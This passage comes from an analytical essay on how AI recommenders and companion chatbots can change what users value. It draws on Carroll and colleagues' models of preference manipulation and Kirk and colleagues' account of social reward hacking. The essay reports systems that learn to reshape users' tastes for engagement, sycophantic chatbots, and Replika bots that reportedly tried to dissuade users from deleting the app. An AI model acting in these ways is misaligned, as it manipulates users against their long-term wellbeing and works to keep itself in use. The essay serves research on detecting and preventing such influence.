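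Researchers who look for harm in real conversations face the circularity in another form. Sharma and colleagues counted a value distortion as having actually occurred only if the transcript contained concrete evidence that the user had adopted a value from the AI system and later expressed regret or discomfort about its influence. Without clear evidence, the classifier marked the case as unknown. This is a sensible way to avoid accusing people of not knowing their own minds. But it can't count a user who adopts a value completely and never regrets it, so it finds incomplete changes more readily than complete ones.

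### Reflecting with a machine's help

Some researchers use AI systems to help people work out what they value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that interviews a person and then predicts which behaviour she would approve of. In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully as it picked apples among other workers' orchards.

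The system sorts examples of the worker's behaviour into groups and shows the person a typical one from each. She explains what is or isn't respectful about each example. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others, and she says whether they matter. If this changes her mind, she can revise her answers.

Next, the system picks an example it finds hard to classify. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of p and "disrespectful" a probability of q, its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|. The uncertainty is 0.2 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 for probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the system would ask about the second example. Finally, the model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

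After the dialogue, which took about 16 minutes on average, participants labelled 50 further scenes themselves. The system's predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful scenes. A version without the reflective dialogue was right 59 per cent of the time. In a second study, nine participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels did better there, at 79 per cent. The samples were small, and all the participants came from one university.

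Participants' ideas of respect changed during the process. Seven of the 21 went back to revise their answers, and several told the interviewers that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection works, and they may be right. Someone who has only thought about whether the worker stays on its own land may be grateful for the reminder that it could also pick up litter.

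But participants labelled the scenes after the dialogue. A system that talked people into its own idea of respect would also have predicted their labels well, and the version without reflection had to predict the judgements of people whose views the dialogue might have changed. To test whether the dialogue improved people's self-knowledge or persuaded them, researchers could ask participants to label some scenes beforehand and again a month later, or ask another group to reflect with a person or alone.

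The same ambiguity arises when people see an AI system's description of their values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people talked with a chatbot called Day. They then compared two charts of their values, one based on their survey answers and the other inferred by a language model from their conversations, and they could read the model's reasons for each score. Five preferred the model's chart. One realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, so for her the chart corrected a mistake. For anyone who just found the model's chart more convincing, it is harder to say whether it reflected values they already had or the chatbot had given them new ones.

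## Systems that optimise satisfaction and can change what satisfies

A chatbot that helps someone reflect can change her values without anyone intending it. When designers reward a system for satisfying its users, changing what users value may also raise the system's score.

Marek's video app, for example, can get him to watch more by finding better football clips or by giving him a taste for something it has more of. Suppose he watches 20 minutes of football a day. For two weeks the app shows him mostly furniture videos, and he watches only 10 minutes a day, so the app loses 140 minutes of viewing. After that he likes furniture videos and watches for an hour a day, 40 minutes more than before, so the app makes up the loss by the fourth day. The app would therefore switch him to furniture if it were designed to maximise his viewing over a year, but not if it counted only this week's viewing.

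A program can learn to change Marek's tastes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour whatever earns the most in total. It is enough that showing furniture to people like him has led to more viewing later. Nobody has to tell the program to change his tastes, and it needs no concept of them.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant rewarded in training for her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

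### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe tasks like these as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step with a number. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward. The model has only one reward function, so engineers who use it assume that the person's preferences stay the same.

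In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each version of the person has a reward function that can score any step, including steps lived by a different version. For instance, Hanna the user can score an evening at the choir, and Hanna the never-user can score an evening with the character.

The state of the world is s, the system's action is a, and the person's cognitive state is θ, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) is the score that the person in state θ gives to a step. T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the action leads to a particular next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones.

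Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In such a case, designers can know how each policy scores by each reward function, and all the probabilities, and still not know what the system should do.

### When it pays to change Bob

Bob, the man whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is in a normatively ambiguous case. These are the scores for a single step:

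| Bob's preferences | The system shows him conspiracy theories | The system does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Changed | +100 | −100 |

The figures for doing nothing come from a second story in the paper's appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to the first. In that story, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired.

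Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. He starts with his original preferences, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. His preferences have changed by the second step, so that step and every later one score 100. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Steps the system counts | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
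|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system therefore scores higher by changing Bob whenever its horizon, the number of steps it counts, is longer than two. But neither version of Bob would give three steps of conspiracy theories a score of 100. They total −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his changed ones. The 100 comes from applying an own-standard comparison step by step, with the first Bob scoring one step and the second Bob scoring two.

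The gain from changing someone can also be much smaller. Carroll and colleagues study a class of cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that a system that maximises the sum of real-time rewards will change the person if its horizon is long enough and the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. If the change lowers the total reward by 1,000 points at once and then adds a tenth of a point per step, it produces a net gain after 10,000 steps.

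Bob's high scores after the change are a reason for the system to change him only if a point means the same to both versions of Bob, and we have no common scale for them. We also can't rely on each version to say how much he minds, because each could gain by exaggerating. With ten steps at stake, the original Bob could lower his score for the first one to −1,000, which would make doing nothing better by 200. The changed Bob could then raise his scores to 200 a step, the original Bob could go lower still, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

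### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Designers could instead score the steps by other preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and none of them works well in every case:

| Objective | Preferences that score the steps | What it recommends for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | Change him | It often rewards changing people |
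| Myopic reward | Those he has now, counting one step only | Leave him alone | It ignores later costs |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, but the system may not affect how they develop | Leave him alone | It may rule out almost everything |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | It can lock him in |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Change him | It ignores his earlier objections |
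| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | It can't improve on how he would have developed |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | It may permit only inaction |

The first three objectives use a person's current preferences. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period come close to the real-time objective, because users click according to what they want at the time. Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow, and a system that optimises only for today does not account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer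 horizons. However, a longer horizon also lets a system influence users over many steps and make up any short-term losses from doing so. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence people.

The constrained objective forbids any influence on users' preferences. But people use some systems because they want to change, and a children's reading app would be of little use if it couldn't make children like books more.

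Scoring by initial preferences would respect what Hanna wanted on arrival. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the designers record his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have stopped. A therapy chatbot could likewise reinforce the unhealthy ways of thinking that a patient endorsed on the first day. Asking again every month may not help, because a person the system has kept from changing may give the same answer.

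A system that follows a user's initial preferences can turn them into someone who dislikes the result. In a case based on Parfit's poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, and his AI assistant could motivate him to do it. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but a system that follows his original ambition keeps encouraging him.

The final-reward objective fails in Bob's case after a single step. He scores the step at 100 if the system shows him a conspiracy theory, which changes him, but at only 10 if it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues think that a common way of training chatbots resembles this objective. People compare finished answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. People can prefer an answer because it is better, but also because it flatters them or hides something from them.

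The natural shifts objective goes by the preferences a person would have had without ever using the system. It would keep Bob away from conspiracy theories and Hanna away from her app. But Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone, so under this objective he would remain an unhappy poet. The privileged objective avoids that if the designers choose the right preferences, perhaps those he would have with full information, but they would then face the earlier disagreements about which preferences those are.

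### What everyone could agree to

Unambiguous desirability, the condition behind the last objective, avoids choosing between a person's preferences by requiring all of them to agree. It compares a system's policy with the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the expected total score of policy π, with every step scored by R<sub>θ</sub>. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

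EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>noop</sub>) for every reachable θ,

where π<sub>noop</sub> is the inaction policy and a cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. ParetoUD then picks a policy that meets this condition and that no other such policy beats by some preferences while at least equalling it by the rest.

If inaction means that Hanna never gets the app, the app has to score at least as well as life N by each set of preferences. It does by P-U (8 against 3), but not by P-N (4 against 7) or by the preferences she had on arrival (5 against 6). Either failure rules the app out. If the company can only offer this app or nothing, the only permitted policy is to offer nothing.

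A redesigned app might pass. Suppose it introduces Hanna to local groups and then mostly leaves her alone:

| Standard of judgement | Life with the redesigned app | Life without an app |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences on arrival | 7 | 6 |
| P-U, from using the original app | 6 | 3 |
| P-N, from using no app | 7 | 7 |
| Her preferences after using the redesigned app | 9 | 6 |

The redesigned app is at least as good as inaction on every row, so the company may offer it. But suppose the company could also run the app in a way that would turn Hanna into a recluse who hates invitations. By the recluse's preferences, life with the redesigned app scores 1 and life without an app scores 4. The redesigned app now fails, even if nobody would run the app that way, because the condition covers every set of preferences that some policy could produce. So the more ways a system can change people, the harder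 it is for any of its policies to pass.

Changing a person's preferences can leave them less satisfied even when the change is better than inaction by every set of preferences they could have. In an appendix example from the 2024 paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three, and since he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, he then drinks two. This outcome is ideal by his original preferences and better than inaction by every other set he could come to have, so ParetoUD selects frightening him. But Charlie's score by his current preferences falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess.

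It isn't always clear what counts as inaction, either, because a video feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks stories by votes would probably show that by default, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice also affects what counts as influence, because they define influence as any difference from how the person's preferences would have developed under inaction. If inaction for Hanna meant an older version of the same app, a new version could pass by being no worse than the old one.

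Designers who use this model must therefore either accept a rule that often permits only inaction or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the second option, since people often help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. They also suggest extending the model to include meta-preferences, which it can't yet express directly.

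### Estimating the preferences a user would have had

The natural shifts objective needs to know what someone's preferences would have been without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how preferences would develop under a recommender that a company hasn't released yet. It has three stages:

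1. The company collects records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
2. A neural network learns to predict each choice from the ones before it. It first estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula then turns these into a predicted choice.
3. The new recommender runs on simulated users. The network predicts a user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the formula produces a choice. The simulation adds this choice to the user's history and repeats the process.

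In the formula, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the items on offer times e<sup>βv</sup>. Here v is how well the item matches the user's preferences, and β is how consistently the user picks what suits them.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users because they could know those users' true preferences. They generated 10,000 sequences of ten choices each and used 7,500 of them to train the network. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and the tastes started close together. The users then drifted towards tastes that were convenient given what they expected to see, so their preferences adapted to their options much as the fox's did. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could score higher by moving them there.

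For comparison, Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how users' tastes would develop naturally. Ideally, users would be able to see and take in everything available and fully control how their tastes changed. The researchers approximated this with a recommender that picks items at random.

The table shows how much engagement each recommender produced over the ten steps. The first column of figures scores the chosen items by the users' actual preferences at the time, and the other two score the same items by different preferences.

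| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under the random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts one step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts long-term engagement, plus a score for each of the other two columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender scored best by the preferences users had while using it, and worst by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. Hanna's life with the app shows the same pattern, and this method tries to estimate a score equivalent to the 4 that the never-user gives that life. But the reported results don't include how users would have scored life with the random recommender, so they don't show which of the two lives was better by any standard.

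The third recommender changed users' tastes much less. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, and a company that depends on advertising might not consider that slight.

The figures in the table use the artificial users' true preferences. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the recommenders that counted long-term engagement were still ranked correctly, but some figures were far off. For the second recommender, the network estimated the last figure as 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The estimate implied that users whose tastes had developed under random recommendations would have mildly liked what this recommender led people to choose, when in fact they would have disliked it.

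### Assumptions that clicks cannot test

With real users, nobody would have the true value of −1.09 to check against. Researchers could check whether the network predicts people's choices correctly, but different preferences can produce the same choices.

Suppose the app offers Marek furniture and football equally often, and he picks furniture 73 per cent of the time. By the formula, β times the difference in how well the two suit him is about 1. A year later he picks furniture 88 per cent of the time, and the product is about 2. Either he now prefers furniture twice as strongly, or he prefers it as much as before but chooses twice as consistently, perhaps because he taps the first chair he sees out of habit. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so more data of this kind can't distinguish between them, and the method has to assume a value for β.

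Carroll and colleagues also tried the method with a formula that didn't match how the artificial users chose, and the method still estimated their preferences fairly well. They add that a worse formula predicted the users' choices less accurately, which a company could notice. This check works for formulas that predict different choices, but it can't help with Marek.

The method also needs records from varied recommenders, because the network has to predict how people will react to things that earlier recommenders seldom showed. Real preferences may depend on much that isn't in the records, such as what a user has come to believe about the world. Marek with a random feed also differs from the never-user, because he would still open the app, see clips about pottery and motorbikes, and perhaps become keen on one of them.

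Other counterfactual questions about recommenders are easier to check. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses evidence from Netflix to estimate how often the service would recommend particular titles under different conditions. It compares these estimates with what happened in each group of an experiment that boosted some titles. Two methods accounted for 62 and 73 per cent of the variation in the observed changes. This check is possible because there is a record of the recommendations made in each group, but there is no record of the tastes that a viewer would have had in a different group.

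A company could still run an experiment in which some new users get a random feed for six months and others get the usual one, then ask both groups to rate the same sample of clips. The ratings would show how the usual feed had changed people's tastes on average, compared with the random one, but not how it had changed Marek's.

A model that ignores changes in the user can mispredict even the user's behaviour. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a person's watch time is the quality of the videos multiplied by her attention span. At each step her attention span halves, and then the quality of the latest video is added to it. If the quality is always 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the quality doubles, a designer who treats her attention span as fixed would expect a watch time of 4. But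 her attention span also rises to 4, so her watch time rises to 8. Dean and colleagues find that research on recommenders mostly uses models like this one to predict and control effects on society, and that there is room for more work on monitoring what actually happens.

### Whether recommendations serve anyone's welfare

The 2024 paper runs into problems even though it assumes that designers already know a person's reward functions. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026), a paper for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, questions whether recommender systems even have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

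On the usual account, these systems estimate what users prefer and use this to recommend things that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral justification, which ranks outcomes by people's welfare and measures welfare by how far their preferences are satisfied. They argue that the justification is defective because research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They say the field relies on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

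To infer Marek's welfare from his clicks, a designer has to assume that he clicks on what he prefers, that these preferences are the ones that matter for his welfare, and that satisfying them makes his life go better. The first assumption could fail if he clicks out of habit, the second if what he prefers is a guilty pleasure, and the third if satisfying his preferences makes him lose sleep.

Khosrowi and Beck criticise the theory behind recommender systems, so their criticism doesn't show that the systems make people worse off. A librarian can suggest good books without a theory of welfare, but can also see when a reader looks tired, and usually isn't paid more when people read more. A company whose program acts on clicks alone relies much more heavily on the claim that clicks track welfare.

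It could also defend its recommender more modestly, as a tool for finding things in a large catalogue. That defence would apply to Marek's football results, which he was looking for anyway, but not to the furniture clips. Khosrowi and Beck leave open the possibility of a sound justification and outline a research programme that might provide one.

### When the system is also a companion

Hanna's character can influence her in ways that a list of videos can't, because she is fond of him. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that people will increasingly feel they have relationships with AI systems as the systems remember more about them and do more for them. This argument depends on the user perceiving a relationship, whether or not the system has feelings.

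Developers usually train a system as if a person's goals were fixed and her feedback showed whether the system had met them. A relationship with the system can change both her goals and her feedback. After a year with her character, Hanna may want different things from an evening, and she may rate a mediocre conversation more highly because she likes him. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for fitting a system to human goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

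"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" describes a failure called social reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that its designers didn't want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions, and gets longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the company, the system or the user intending it.

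Kirk and colleagues report that chatbots from the companion app Replika have tried to dissuade users from deleting it. They add that a system can keep its users without such appeals, since users of companion apps have described heartbreak when a company changed its rules and grief when a service shut down.

Kirk and colleagues argue that this leaves designers with three questions: whether a companion should favour what its user wants now or what would help her later, how it can leave her choices her own while influencing what she wants, and how it can offer company without drawing her away from other people. These resemble the earlier problems of weighing Hanna's selves, judging how her preferences came about and deciding whether a character counts as someone to confide in. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a system could sometimes make itself less convenient so that its user keeps up her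 own skills. They also propose monitoring for patterns that users wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. Such monitoring would help Hanna more in her third month than after a year, when she would endorse almost everything about the app.

### Incentives and effects

The example of Bob shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, but it doesn't show that any actual system does so. In the simulation with artificial users, the recommender did learn to change their tastes, although nobody had instructed it to. But Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing tastes would improve the recommender's results, and they say that not every real setting is like that. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

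In the month-long British trial, friendlier chatbots made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, and in the American trials, sycophantic chatbots affected how people saw their friends. Because the researchers chose how the chatbots behaved, these studies of real people show the effects of such behaviour, but they do not show that training for satisfaction produces it.

There is some evidence for the missing link. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that training chatbots to win users' approval also makes them sycophantic. But flattery could win approval because people already like it, without changing anyone's preferences. The effects on friendships might then be a side effect that doesn't increase the system's reward. They would be just as real for Hanna, but removing the flattery may be enough to fix them. If changing users does increase the reward, the designer has to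 change the reward or limit the system's influence.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one chatbot on how users rate each answer straight away, and another on how similar users rate their conversations over several months. They would then assign new users to the two chatbots at random and ask them to rate the same set of recorded conversations at the start and end of the experiment. If users of the second chatbot came to rate its style of conversation more highly, and the behaviour that caused this had lowered the chatbot's early ratings, that would be good evidence that it had learned to change what satisfies people, though not that the change was bad or good for them.
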